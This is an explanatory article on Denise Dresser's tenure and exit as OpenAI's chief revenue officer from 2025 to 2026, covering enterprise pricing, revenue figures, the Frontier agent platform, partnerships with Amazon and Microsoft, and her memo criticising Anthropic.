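# Denise Dresser's exit as OpenAI chief revenue officer, August 2026

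## OpenAI's business customers and the job of revenue chief, to December 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced on 13 August 2026 that Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, would leave after a transition period (OpenAI, 2026). Her replacement is Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a security company that Google had recently bought. Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace chat service Slack, had joined in December 2025. *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (Axios, 2026) noted that she was leaving less than a year into the role.

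Dresser's job was to sell OpenAI's products to organisations. The company had become known through individual users, but by the time she arrived it was trying to earn far more from employers, competing with Google and with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What OpenAI sold to businesses

An organisation in late 2025 could pay for its staff to use ChatGPT, build OpenAI's models into its own software, or do both.

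OpenAI sold the workplace versions of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT for Work, by the seat, one for each user. ChatGPT Business, for smaller teams, cost $25 per seat per month on an annual plan until April 2026, when the company cut the price to $20, according to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). At the earlier price, a firm with 100 users paid $30,000 a year regardless of how much they used it. OpenAI sold ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations, by contract.

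OpenAI charges by the token, not by the seat, for its API, which lets a company's own programs call OpenAI's models. Tokens are fragments of text, slightly shorter than a word on average, and OpenAI charges separately for those the customer sends (input) and those the model writes (output). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), published two days after Dresser's appointment, listed the new model at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for the older GPT-5.1. Input already stored from an earlier request cost 90 per cent less.

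Companies used the API mostly for software that their own customers see, such as an assistant or a search function inside an app. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that over 9,000 organisations had each run more than 10 billion tokens through the API, and nearly 200 of them had passed a trillion. At GPT-5.1's list prices, 10 billion tokens cost between $12,500, if all of it is uncached input, and $100,000, if all of it is output. A trillion cost $1.25 million to $10 million. Actual bills will have differed, since customers also use cheaper models and cached input, but the range gives an idea of how much these heaviest users could matter to a sales team.

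Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and changing software, had no separate seat price in 2025. OpenAI included it in the Plus and Pro plans for individuals and in the Business, Edu and Enterprise plans for organisations. From 20 October, Codex jobs run in the cloud also counted towards each customer's usage. OpenAI introduced Codex-only seats, billed by usage, in April 2026.

In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it had passed a million business customers. The total in OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) includes every organisation that actively pays for business use, through ChatGPT for Work or the developer platform, so Walmart and a design studio with a handful of seats each count as one customer. OpenAI reported more than 7 million seats, up 40 per cent in two months. That is an average of about seven seats per customer, so no more than about 7 per cent of customers can have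 had 100 seats or more, and most of the million were small accounts. Dresser's experience was with large accounts. Before Slack, she had led sales teams at its parent company, Salesforce, that served some of Salesforce's biggest and most complex customers.

### What a chief revenue officer does

A chief revenue officer runs a company's sales staff and usually its "customer success" staff, who help customers use the product after they sign so that they renew and buy more. OpenAI gave Dresser both when it appointed her on 9 December 2025, describing the job as global revenue strategy across enterprise and customer success (OpenAI, 2025). The description does not mention consumer subscriptions.

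Individual subscriptions to ChatGPT need little selling, because people can try the free version first, pay by card and cancel the next month. ChatGPT Business works in much the same way, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Business overview* calls it a self-serve plan. The 2026 version of that page directs customers to a contract if they need purchase orders or payment by invoice, or want OpenAI to retain none of their data. A bank or a hospital group is likely to want several of these, and its lawyers and security staff will want to read the terms.

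OpenAI also sells extra usage differently to small teams and large customers. Under the rules that its *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* set out in 2026, a small team that uses up its allowance can buy credits on a settings page. An Enterprise customer buys a shared pool of credits through its account team, on terms in an order form. If the pool runs out, advanced features pause until the customer buys more or accepts charges for the excess. Somebody at OpenAI therefore has to estimate with each large customer how much its staff will use, and return to the customer when the estimate is wrong.

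Much of the rest of the work is persuasion. Aliisa Rosenthal, who became OpenAI's head of sales in June 2022, told a Fortune reporter that, by her estimate, almost half of a sale is spent making buyers and users comfortable with how the system works, what happens to their data and whether they can trust it (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC*). OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's popularity helped, because trials were shorter and rollouts smoother when employees already knew the chatbot, but it published no figures for the effect. Ashley Kramer, who held the title of chief revenue officer at OpenAI in September 2025, said at a conference that the company could also take what it had learned at one bank to the next (Goldman, 2025, *For OpenAI's chief revenue officer, research chops rather than 'big marketing efforts'*).

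Revenue from a signed contract is less certain than it was with older software, because a customer billed by token use pays little if it hardly uses the product. That is one reason to put sales and customer success under the same executive.

### Annualized revenue

AI companies mostly report their growth as annualized revenue, or run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days. Revenue of about $3.6 billion in 28 days thus gives a run rate of about $47 billion, which Anthropic reported in May 2026.

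The resulting run rate is what a year would bring if every month were like the last one, so a fast-growing company has not yet earned that much. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gave the company's run rate as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. If the rate climbed in a straight line from $6 billion to $20 billion during 2025, OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year, roughly two thirds of the $20 billion run rate. A single large payment within the 28 days can also inflate the run rate, because it is counted thirteen times.

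### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025

OpenAI was large but unprofitable. In *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025), published by Fortune, the Associated Press reported that it had more than 800 million weekly users, most of them on the free version, and was valued at $500 billion. It had also taken on more than $1 trillion in obligations, about fifty times its annualized revenue, to the cloud providers and chipmakers that supply its computing power. In September, Goldman had cited a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously estimated.

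Friar defended the spending by arguing that revenue follows computing capacity. Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and revenue rose about tenfold over the same years. It isn't possible to tell from three yearly figures which caused the other to rise, since a company with more paying customers also rents more computers. But the commitments made fast growth necessary, and the AP interpreted Dresser's appointment as a message to wary investors that OpenAI was serious about making a profit. OpenAI itself spoke of helping more businesses put AI to work.

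Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, less than half of OpenAI's $20 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative size, because Anthropic counted sales through its cloud partners before the partners took their share, while OpenAI counted only what remained afterward. The gap in business sales was smaller than these totals suggest, because Anthropic depended much more on businesses. Holmes reported in *OpenAI's Sales Chief Sees 'Paradigm Shift' in Corporate AI Spending* that individuals paying for ChatGPT supplied the vast majority of OpenAI's sales when it was still aiming for nearly $4 billion in yearly revenue.

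Anthropic entered the business market through software development. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that works directly on a programmer's files. OpenAI launched a comparable Codex tool in April and a web version in May, but did not combine them into one product until late summer.

Programming suits AI agents because tests catch many of the mistakes in a program, so both the agent and the buyer can use them to check much of the work. Programmers are also expensive, so saving an hour of their time is worth paying for. And coding agents use far more tokens than an office worker with a chatbot, because they read many files, write a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Suppose one job takes in 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. At GPT-5.2's prices, the input costs $3.50 and the output $1.40, a total of $4.90 before any discount for stored input. A programmer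 who starts ten of these jobs a day, 20 days a month, runs up a monthly bill of $980, nearly forty times the price of a ChatGPT Business seat.

Most of that money came after December 2025, because companies' coding bills surged in 2026. OpenAI was catching up quickly from a low base. It reported in November that Codex usage had grown tenfold since August, but in December it still described large companies' adoption of the product as early. In the view of one analyst firm, Anthropic had the better reputation among these buyers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* linked businesses' idea of practical AI primarily with Anthropic.

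OpenAI's leadership, meanwhile, was worried about its consumer business. In early December the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed employees to declare a "code red" and told them to improve ChatGPT and delay other products. Google had released Gemini 3, the latest version of its own assistant, in November.

### Who ran sales before Dresser

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ran OpenAI's commercial side. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) says that Altman expanded Lightcap's role in March 2025 to cover business and day-to-day operations, including partnerships and infrastructure. Dresser was to report to Lightcap, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack CEO as its chief revenue officer*.

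Several people had led sales under Lightcap, with titles that changed as the company grew. Rosenthal joined in 2022 as the first commercial hire, when OpenAI had a couple of sales representatives, little to sell and almost no customers except developers. She told Goldman that in her second week she asked Lightcap why the company had no application, and he replied, "Should we?" ChatGPT came out about six months later, and her organisation eventually grew to more than 300 people. By the time she left, the sales team worked in a different building from the engineers, and she had begun to miss the technical side. Giancarlo Lionetti, whom Holmes calls OpenAI's sales chief, was chief commercial officer.

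Kramer joined OpenAI in May 2025 after running revenue, strategy and marketing at the software company GitLab. According to her biography in Cloudflare's *Speaker Details*, a corporate event page, she was responsible for OpenAI's global go-to-market, which covers the staff who sell, market and support the products. Kramer had the same title as Dresser and a similar job.

The AP was therefore mistaken when it called Dresser OpenAI's first chief of revenue. OpenAI had not used the word "first", but it announced the appointment under a line about expanding its leadership and named no predecessor, which may be why the post looked new. The AP did not mention Kramer either. Lightcap was still running the commercial functions in January 2026, after Dresser had arrived.

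Rosenthal had already expanded the sales organisation to more than 300 people when Dresser took over. OpenAI credited her in August 2026 with having "built the team", but it can only have meant that she enlarged or reshaped it.

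## Dresser's appointment and first months, December 2025 to early April 2026

### From Salesforce to OpenAI

Dresser had spent most of her career selling software to large companies. According to Silicon Republic, she was a regional manager at Oracle, the database company, before she joined Salesforce as a regional vice-president. Salesforce is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. UC Today reported that she later became Salesforce's executive vice-president of enterprise sales and then president of its Accelerated Industries division.

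In November 2023 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, put Dresser in charge of Slack, whose previous chief executive had left a week earlier to run the dating company Bumble. Salesforce had announced in 2020 that it was buying Slack for $27.7 billion, and Dresser had helped integrate it into the parent company, according to an AP report carried by Fortune. She continued that work as Slack's chief executive and also oversaw its AI features. Slack began to summarise channels and threads and explain company jargon, and its helper program, Slackbot, became an AI assistant.

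In early December 2025 Benioff told Salesforce staff that Dresser was leaving, and Wired reported the move. OpenAI announced her appointment on Tuesday 9 December. Salesforce thanked her for 14 years of service and made Slack's chief product officer, Rob Seaman, the interim head of Slack. Dresser was to run enterprise revenue and customer success at OpenAI under Lightcap.

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said in the company's announcement that OpenAI wanted to put AI tools into the hands of millions of workers and that Dresser "has led that kind of shift before", presumably at Slack. Her remark does not explain why OpenAI wanted a new revenue chief only seven months after Kramer had joined.

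Dresser's exact start date is unclear. TechRadar gave December, but on 8 April she wrote that she had just finished her first 90 days, which would put her start in early January. By 90 days, she may have meant the first quarter of the year.

One of Dresser's early jobs was to repair a sales partnership with Databricks, which sells database software. In 2025 OpenAI had agreed that Databricks would offer OpenAI's products alongside its own. The Information, in a profile of Dresser published about six months after she joined, reported that some potential customers did not know which company's salespeople to call, and that the two sales teams were sometimes poorly coordinated. Dresser worked with executives at both companies to fix this, and in 2026 the companies together won the car rental firm Hertz and the consulting firm KPMG as customers. Andy Kofoid, who runs Databricks' field operations,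 said she had played a "big part" in improving the relationship. His praise may be generous because Databricks sells OpenAI's products, but he described a specific problem and two named customers.

### Dresser and Barret Zoph

Within weeks of Dresser's arrival, press reports named Barret Zoph as the head of OpenAI's push into business. Zoph, a researcher, had left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, where he was chief technology officer. He returned in mid-January 2026. About a week later, The Information reported on a memo in which Simo chose him to lead the enterprise effort. Szkutak (2026), in *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026*, took the report to mean that Zoph would lead AI sales to enterprises, and asked OpenAI for confirmation. In June, The Verge's reporter Hayden Field still called him the head of enterprise AI sales. If these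 descriptions were right, Zoph and Dresser had the same job.

Goldman's summary of the memo suggests a different arrangement. Simo was appointing general managers for ChatGPT, enterprise, Codex and advertising so that research, product and engineering staff would work more closely together. Lightcap gave up product and engineering for enterprise but kept the commercial functions, so sales stayed with Dresser, who reported to him.

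So Zoph most likely ran the enterprise products and Dresser sold them. Zoph's research background fits this, as does an April memo from Simo that put Dresser in charge of all the commercial teams and did not mention Zoph. But this is an inference, and Goldman's summary also describes Zoph's job as leading the effort to sell AI products to businesses. The two jobs would have overlapped anyway. If a bank refused to sign until OpenAI added a security feature, Dresser's staff would have needed Zoph's engineers to build it.

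Zoph left in June, five months after his return. OpenAI confirmed his departure to Field (*Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, 2026), and Zoph posted a goodbye message to colleagues. Field gives no reason for his departure. OpenAI announced Dresser's departure about two months later.

### How Frontier works

The main new product Dresser had to sell in these months was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build, run and control AI agents. OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026. Dresser told reporters on a briefing call that most companies still lacked a simple way to use agents inside the business without reworking everything, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

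Simo explained the problem from her time as chief executive of Instacart, the grocery delivery company. She said at a press briefing that her teams there had assessed hundreds of software vendors and spent months connecting the tools they chose, and that each tool handled one task well but could not exchange information with the others (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*).

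One of OpenAI's own examples is an agent that deals with a customer's complaint from beginning to end. To use such an agent through Frontier, a company would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company connects its existing systems. OpenAI (2026) lists data warehouses (large databases that pool a company's records), CRM software, ticketing tools and internal applications. The data stays where it is. The agent can now find the complaint in one system and the customer's order in another.
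2. The company chooses its agents. It can build them itself, get them from OpenAI or bring in those of other vendors.
3. It gives each agent an identity of its own, much like an employee's account, with explicit permissions. It might allow the complaints agent to read orders and update tickets, for example, but not to open payroll files.
4. The agent does the work. It can read and edit files, run code and use other software, either on the company's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. It also stores memories of past cases for later use.
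5. Managers check the results with built-in evaluation tools and correct the agent where it does badly.

In the complaints example, the agent looks up the customer, checks company policy, files the update and passes the case to a person only when it needs to. That last step is important, but OpenAI says little about it in its launch announcement. The company promises "guardrails" and suitability for regulated industries, but does not explain two things a bank's security staff would want to know before signing: who decides when an agent must stop and ask, and what happens when it tries something outside its permissions.

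OpenAI also sends its own staff, called forward deployed engineers, to work alongside the customer's teams. They help get agents into daily use and tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short.

When it launched Frontier, OpenAI reported results from two companies it did not name. At a manufacturer, engineers had spent nearly half their time looking for the causes of failed hardware tests. Agents that searched the logs, documents and code cut this work from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. At an investment company, agents gave salespeople over 90 per cent more time with customers. Because OpenAI released Frontier only that day, and only to a limited set of customers, these results probably came more from its earlier custom work than from the finished platform.

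Frontier also had fewer early users than Axios suggested when it reported that dozens of companies had already adopted it. OpenAI named six first adopters (HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber). It said that dozens of existing customers, including Cisco, T-Mobile and the bank BBVA, had piloted Frontier's "approach", but many pilots do not lead to a large contract.

### Competing with Dresser's old employer

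Frontier put OpenAI in competition with companies such as Salesforce, which charge by the seat. Goldman pointed out that a customer has less reason to pay for so many seats if an agent can run a sales process without anyone logging in to Salesforce. Shareholders of the big software companies were already nervous, because Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, in January and added tools for legal and marketing staff in the week of Frontier's launch.

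Simo denied that OpenAI wanted to displace these companies. She said OpenAI would not build everything itself, and that Frontier could help smaller software firms reach large customers. Salesforce and Microsoft, however, had their own agent products, built into the software that already held their customers' data. They were betting that customers would prefer an agent specialised in one system, while OpenAI was betting on one that works across all their systems. OpenAI's approach suits the complaints example better, since the order and the complaint may be stored in different companies' software. A customer gains much less from adding another supplier for a task that stays within the CRM.

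Axios described Anthropic and Google as more competitive than OpenAI among businesses, citing Anthropic's coding and office agents and Google's strong existing relationships with large companies. Greg Osuri, who runs the technology company Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's broad focus had brought early success but was now hurting it.

### What the consulting firms add

On 23 February OpenAI announced multiyear partnerships, called the Frontier Alliances, with the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. According to TechInformed, Dresser told CNBC that OpenAI had turned to the consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. Google had such relationships of its own.

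According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and BCG advise a customer's leadership on where to start with agents, how to reorganise work around them and how to persuade staff to use them. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, and they connect Frontier to the customer's data and software. At an insurer, McKinsey might help decide whether agents should handle simple claims and what the claims staff would then do, while Accenture connects the agents to the claims database.

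All four firms agreed to set up dedicated teams and have them certified on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI promised them technical help and advance information about its product plans. The arrangement let Dresser's sales organisation reach many more customers than it could have by hiring, but outside firms would do much of the work of persuading customers and installing the technology. Fortune (2026) said the deal made the threat to traditional software companies more concrete, and predicted tension between them and the consultancies.

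### The reshuffle of April 2026

By spring OpenAI was cutting other projects to focus on business customers and programmers. In March Simo told staff that the company would no longer be distracted by "side quests", and it dropped its video generator, Sora, to free computing power and other resources for enterprise and coding tools.

On 3 April, less than four months after OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment, her job grew considerably. Simo, by then chief executive of AGI (artificial general intelligence) deployment, announced several changes in a memo to staff, which Field printed in full in *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*.

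Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to run special projects and report directly to Altman. His main task was a planned joint venture with private equity firms, which could bring OpenAI's products into the companies they own. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) put the venture's reported value at $10 billion before new investment. Dresser took over the rest of Lightcap's work, apart from government sales and the OpenAI for Countries programme, which went to the strategy chief, Jason Kwon. She kept the title of chief revenue officer and now reported to Simo.

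Simo was going on medical leave for several weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over products in her absence, while Dresser, Kwon and finance chief Friar shared responsibility for the business side. The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, was also stepping down for health reasons, and her interim replacement reported to Kwon.

Axios later described Dresser as having filled in for both Lightcap and Simo. That is fair for Lightcap, since she inherited almost all of his commercial teams, but it goes too far for Simo, since Dresser had only a share of the business side and none of the product side. She also did not control all of OpenAI's sales to businesses. Lightcap kept the private equity venture, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described as a way to sell software to businesses.

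Dresser's new manager, Simo, was stepping away immediately, and the memo did not say whom Dresser should report to in the meantime. Simo expected to be back soon, but she left OpenAI in July, and Lightcap left in August.

### The note of 8 April

Five days after the reshuffle, OpenAI published a note by Dresser on its business strategy, *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026). She wrote that she had met hundreds of customers and that many of them complained of AI tools that did not work together, much as Simo had complained about Instacart's. She proposed two products in response. Frontier would run and govern all of a company's agents, and employees would work with those agents through a single "superapp" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and a web-browsing agent.

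She also repeated OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT's popularity, by then 900 million weekly users, made it easier to introduce at work. She offered as an example her own sales staff, who used an agent to research companies that had contacted OpenAI, score them, email the promising ones and update the CRM.

She named Goldman Sachs, State Farm and "Phillips" as new customers, and DoorDash, Thermo Fisher, the coding company Cursor and the Japanese internet company LY Corporation as existing customers that were buying more. She gave no contract values. State Farm and Thermo Fisher had appeared in the Frontier launch in February.

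Codex had reached 3 million weekly users, and Dresser wrote that it had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. If she meant users, Codex had fewer than 600,000 in early January. But an unknown number of the 3 million were individual subscribers, who did not come from enterprise sales.

The API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day. At GPT-5.2's list prices, a year of that traffic would cost customers about $13.8 billion if it were all new input, but only $1.4 billion if it were all input stored from earlier requests. Output costs eight times as much as new input. Dresser did not say how the traffic was divided among the three, and many customers use cheaper models, so the figure shows heavy use but can't be reliably converted into revenue.

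The most important figure in the note was enterprise's share of revenue, which Dresser put at more than 40 per cent. She wrote that enterprise revenue was on track to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. Friar had given almost the same figures in January, though less firmly. She told CNBC at the World Economic Forum that enterprise was already 40 per cent of OpenAI's business and could reach 50 per cent by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*.

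Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that 80 per cent of his company's business came from enterprises. Multiplying each company's enterprise share by its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 gives about $8 billion for OpenAI and about $7 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's lead among businesses was narrow, even allowing for the companies' different ways of counting sales through cloud partners.

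The two 40 per cent figures suggest that enterprise revenue had not yet grown much faster than consumer revenue in Dresser's first months, but they don't show how fast either grew. A share stays the same when both parts of the business grow at the same rate, whether that rate is high or zero. Suppose that enterprise's share rose from 40 to 42 per cent between January and April. If OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at $20 billion, enterprise revenue would have grown from $8 billion to $8.4 billion, or 5 per cent. If the total had risen to $24 billion, enterprise revenue would have reached about $10.1 billion, a rise of 26 per cent, and consumer revenue would have grown by 16 per cent. Dresser gave neither the total nor an exact share, so her note isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

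Enterprise revenue started at $8 billion and consumer revenue at $12 billion. To reach OpenAI's target of equal revenue from the two, enterprise would need to grow by 50 per cent if consumer revenue stood still, or by 88 per cent if consumer revenue grew by a quarter, to $15 billion. Enterprise could grow more slowly and still reach the target if consumer revenue shrank, but investors would like that much less. Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by August, months ahead of schedule, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

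## The April 2026 memo on beating Anthropic

On Sunday 12 April 2026, four days after publishing her note on enterprise AI, Dresser sent OpenAI's staff a four-page memo about winning business customers. CNBC reported on it, and The Verge published the full text. Dresser was much blunter in the memo than in the public note. She complained about the limits of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, explained how OpenAI could make itself hard to replace, and criticised Anthropic at length.

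Earlier in April, Anthropic seemed to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue. It had announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* compared the $30 billion with the $2 billion a month that OpenAI had reported a week before, which comes to about $24 billion a year.

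### The five priorities

Dresser set five priorities for the enterprise business: better models for work, the Frontier agent platform, sales through Amazon, selling OpenAI's products together, and deployment (getting AI into daily use at customers). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*, she wrote that business AI had entered a "more mature phase" in which a powerful model was no longer enough to persuade customers, who now wanted to know how well a product fitted their workflows and controls.

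She still put models first. She expected OpenAI's next one, code-named Spud, to make all the company's products "significantly better". API customers pay by use, so a model that can finish longer and harder jobs should bring in more jobs, though not necessarily more money per job. Altman said in a Stratechery interview later that month that the newly released GPT-5.5, presumably Spud, cost much more per token than GPT-5.4 but needed far fewer tokens for the same answer. If the price per token doubled and the number of tokens fell by 60 per cent, a job that cost $10 would cost $8, and OpenAI would earn more only if the customer sent it more than 25 per cent more jobs.

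Altman was also surprised by how much of the demand was for the most capable models, whatever their price. A company with the second-best model can therefore lose a lot of business quickly. It can also win that business back, because many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release does better at a particular task, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Dresser's other priorities were partly ways to keep customers when a competitor had the better model.

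Dresser wanted Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, to make the company "harder to replace and more central to how work gets done". An insurer that has set up Frontier's connections, permissions and agent memories would have to redo much of that work to leave. Frontier also accepts other vendors' agents, so the insurer could switch to those and still pay OpenAI for the platform.

Ben Thompson, of the technology business newsletter Stratechery, compared Frontier to Foundry, Palantir's software for combining an organisation's scattered data. According to the consultancy Ray Data Co's notes on his article *OpenAI’s Memos, Frontier, Amazon and Anthropic* (2026), Thompson considered combining the data the hard part of the business and the best protection against competitors. Ray Data Co concluded instead that customers should keep control of their data and their agents' memories, and it planned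 to show clients Dresser's phrase as a warning. It sells that kind of advice, but a bank's purchasing department could easily reach the same conclusion.

Selling the products together was meant to turn small accounts into large ones. A firm with 100 ChatGPT Business seats at $20 a month each pays $24,000 a year. If ten of its programmers also start running ten coding-agent jobs a day each, that would cost $980 a month per programmer at GPT-5.2's list prices, or $117,600 a year in total. The firm's bill would be almost six times as large without OpenAI having to find a new customer. Bundling can also help retain customers, because a competitor that offers only a better coding agent has to persuade the firm to deal with a second supplier.

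Dresser wrote that nine-figure multiyear deals were becoming more common. A $100 million contract over three years is worth about $33 million a year, the same as about 139,000 seats at $20 a month. Few employers have that many office workers, so deals of this size probably also depend on heavy API or agent use.

Deployment matters for a similar reason, since a customer billed by use pays little until its systems are connected. OpenAI had its own engineers and the four Frontier Alliance consultancies to help connect them. The planned venture with private equity firms, which became the deployment company, had much the same purpose but remained under Lightcap.

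### Why OpenAI wanted to be on Amazon's cloud

Most large companies rent computing power from a cloud provider, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the biggest. Its customers can use AI models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock offered Claude but not the models behind ChatGPT. Its only OpenAI models were open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In mid-April 2026, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was still the exclusive host for OpenAI's core APIs, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and received a share of OpenAI's revenue, including from deals with other cloud providers.

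AWS customers could still call OpenAI's API over the internet, and many start-ups did. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in the Stratechery interview that this left each customer to connect the models to its own data and applications. An insurer that keeps its claims records on AWS, for example, already has rules for which employees and programs may read them. If it sends claims to OpenAI separately, its security staff have to approve another supplier, decide what data may leave and set up a second system of permissions. An agent inside Bedrock can use the existing permissions, the data stays in the insurer's private part of Amazon's cloud, and Amazon is the first contact if something breaks.

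This is what Dresser meant when she wrote that the Microsoft partnership, though "foundational" to OpenAI's success, "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Thompson agreed that it had limited OpenAI. He wrote that many businesses cared first about having models on the cloud they already used, which gave Anthropic a real advantage because Claude was available on all the big clouds.

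OpenAI had begun to deal with the problem in February, when it announced its partnership with Amazon. The agreement had several parts:

- Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.
- OpenAI would buy more than $100 billion of cloud services over eight years. That averages at least $12.5 billion a year, or about half of OpenAI's annualized revenue in April.
- Amazon would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*.
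- The two companies would build a system for running agents on AWS, later named Bedrock Managed Agents.

The joint system seems to have been a way around Microsoft's exclusive rights. Thompson interviewed Altman and Garman about it on Friday 24 April, while those rights were still in force, and said he did not think OpenAI could simply offer its models on AWS. Altman confirmed that customers got direct API access on Azure, while Amazon would sell a managed service with the models inside it.

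Dresser called demand for the Amazon offering since February "frankly staggering". She was describing enquiries, because Amazon did not start selling OpenAI's leading models until 28 April. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) quotes Garman as likewise saying that customers had asked for them "for a really long time", though he had an obvious interest in the launch.

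Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on Monday 27 April, 15 days after the memo. Two companies would normally need longer than that to renegotiate terms of this size, so the memo probably did not prompt the change. Thompson listed the new terms from Microsoft's announcement:

- OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. Azure still gets them first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
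- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, at the same percentage but up to a fixed total.

Thompson thought the deal made sense for Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, because the exclusive rights were hurting its investment. OpenAI gave up its income from Azure sales in return for access to Amazon's customers.

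Selling through Bedrock makes OpenAI's models easier to buy, but it also makes it easier for customers to switch between them and Claude, which Amazon offers under the same contract and security rules. Dresser's strategy did not remove this drawback, which worked against her aim of using Frontier to make OpenAI harder to leave.

### Compute, coding and control

Dresser criticised Anthropic for buying too little computing power, depending on coding, preaching fear and inflating its revenue. Anthropic had no immediate comment when Axios reported on the memo. Any answers it has given come mostly from later statements and its IPO prospectus.

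Dresser called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep" and argued that its customers suffered from usage limits and less reliable service. OpenAI had made a similar argument to investors a few days earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent them a note after Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model.

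Thompson accepted this criticism, and Anthropic's later accounts support it. Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 times in the third. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the resulting fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. Anthropic would not have needed to buy so much at short notice if it had reserved enough in advance.

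Anthropic kept growing despite the shortage, with revenue rising from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. By the time Dresser wrote the memo, it had also started buying computing capacity on a much larger scale. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (Long, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relayed figures from a confidential prospectus that Reuters had obtained. Anthropic's binding commitments for hosting and computing stood at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, and its long-term commitments passed $417 billion by early 2026. They covered 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, compared with about 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025, although contracted capacity can take years to arrive.

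By November Anthropic's total commitments had reached about $895 billion, and commentators had begun to worry that it had committed to too much compute rather than too little. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic would owe this money even if its customers left, which they could do at any time.

Dresser wrote in the same memo that OpenAI's main constraint was capacity rather than demand. If she meant computing power, OpenAI had a version of the problem she blamed Anthropic for. She may also have meant the staff who install the products.

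Her criticism of Anthropic's focus on coding was weaker. She granted that coding had given Anthropic a way into companies, but considered it too narrow a base. Thompson disagreed, because agents do much of their office work by writing code. For example, an agent may write a short program to compare two years of sales figures. OpenAI was itself putting more resources into Codex at the time.

Anthropic also sold products other than coding tools, including Cowork, its agent for office work, and later products for documents and design. Its published accounts divide revenue into usage charges (79 per cent in the first nine months of 2026) and subscriptions (21 per cent), so they do not show how much comes from coding. They do show that it relied heavily on a few buyers in 2025, when two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of its revenue. No customer exceeded 10 per cent in the first nine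 months of 2026, but the five largest still accounted for about a quarter.

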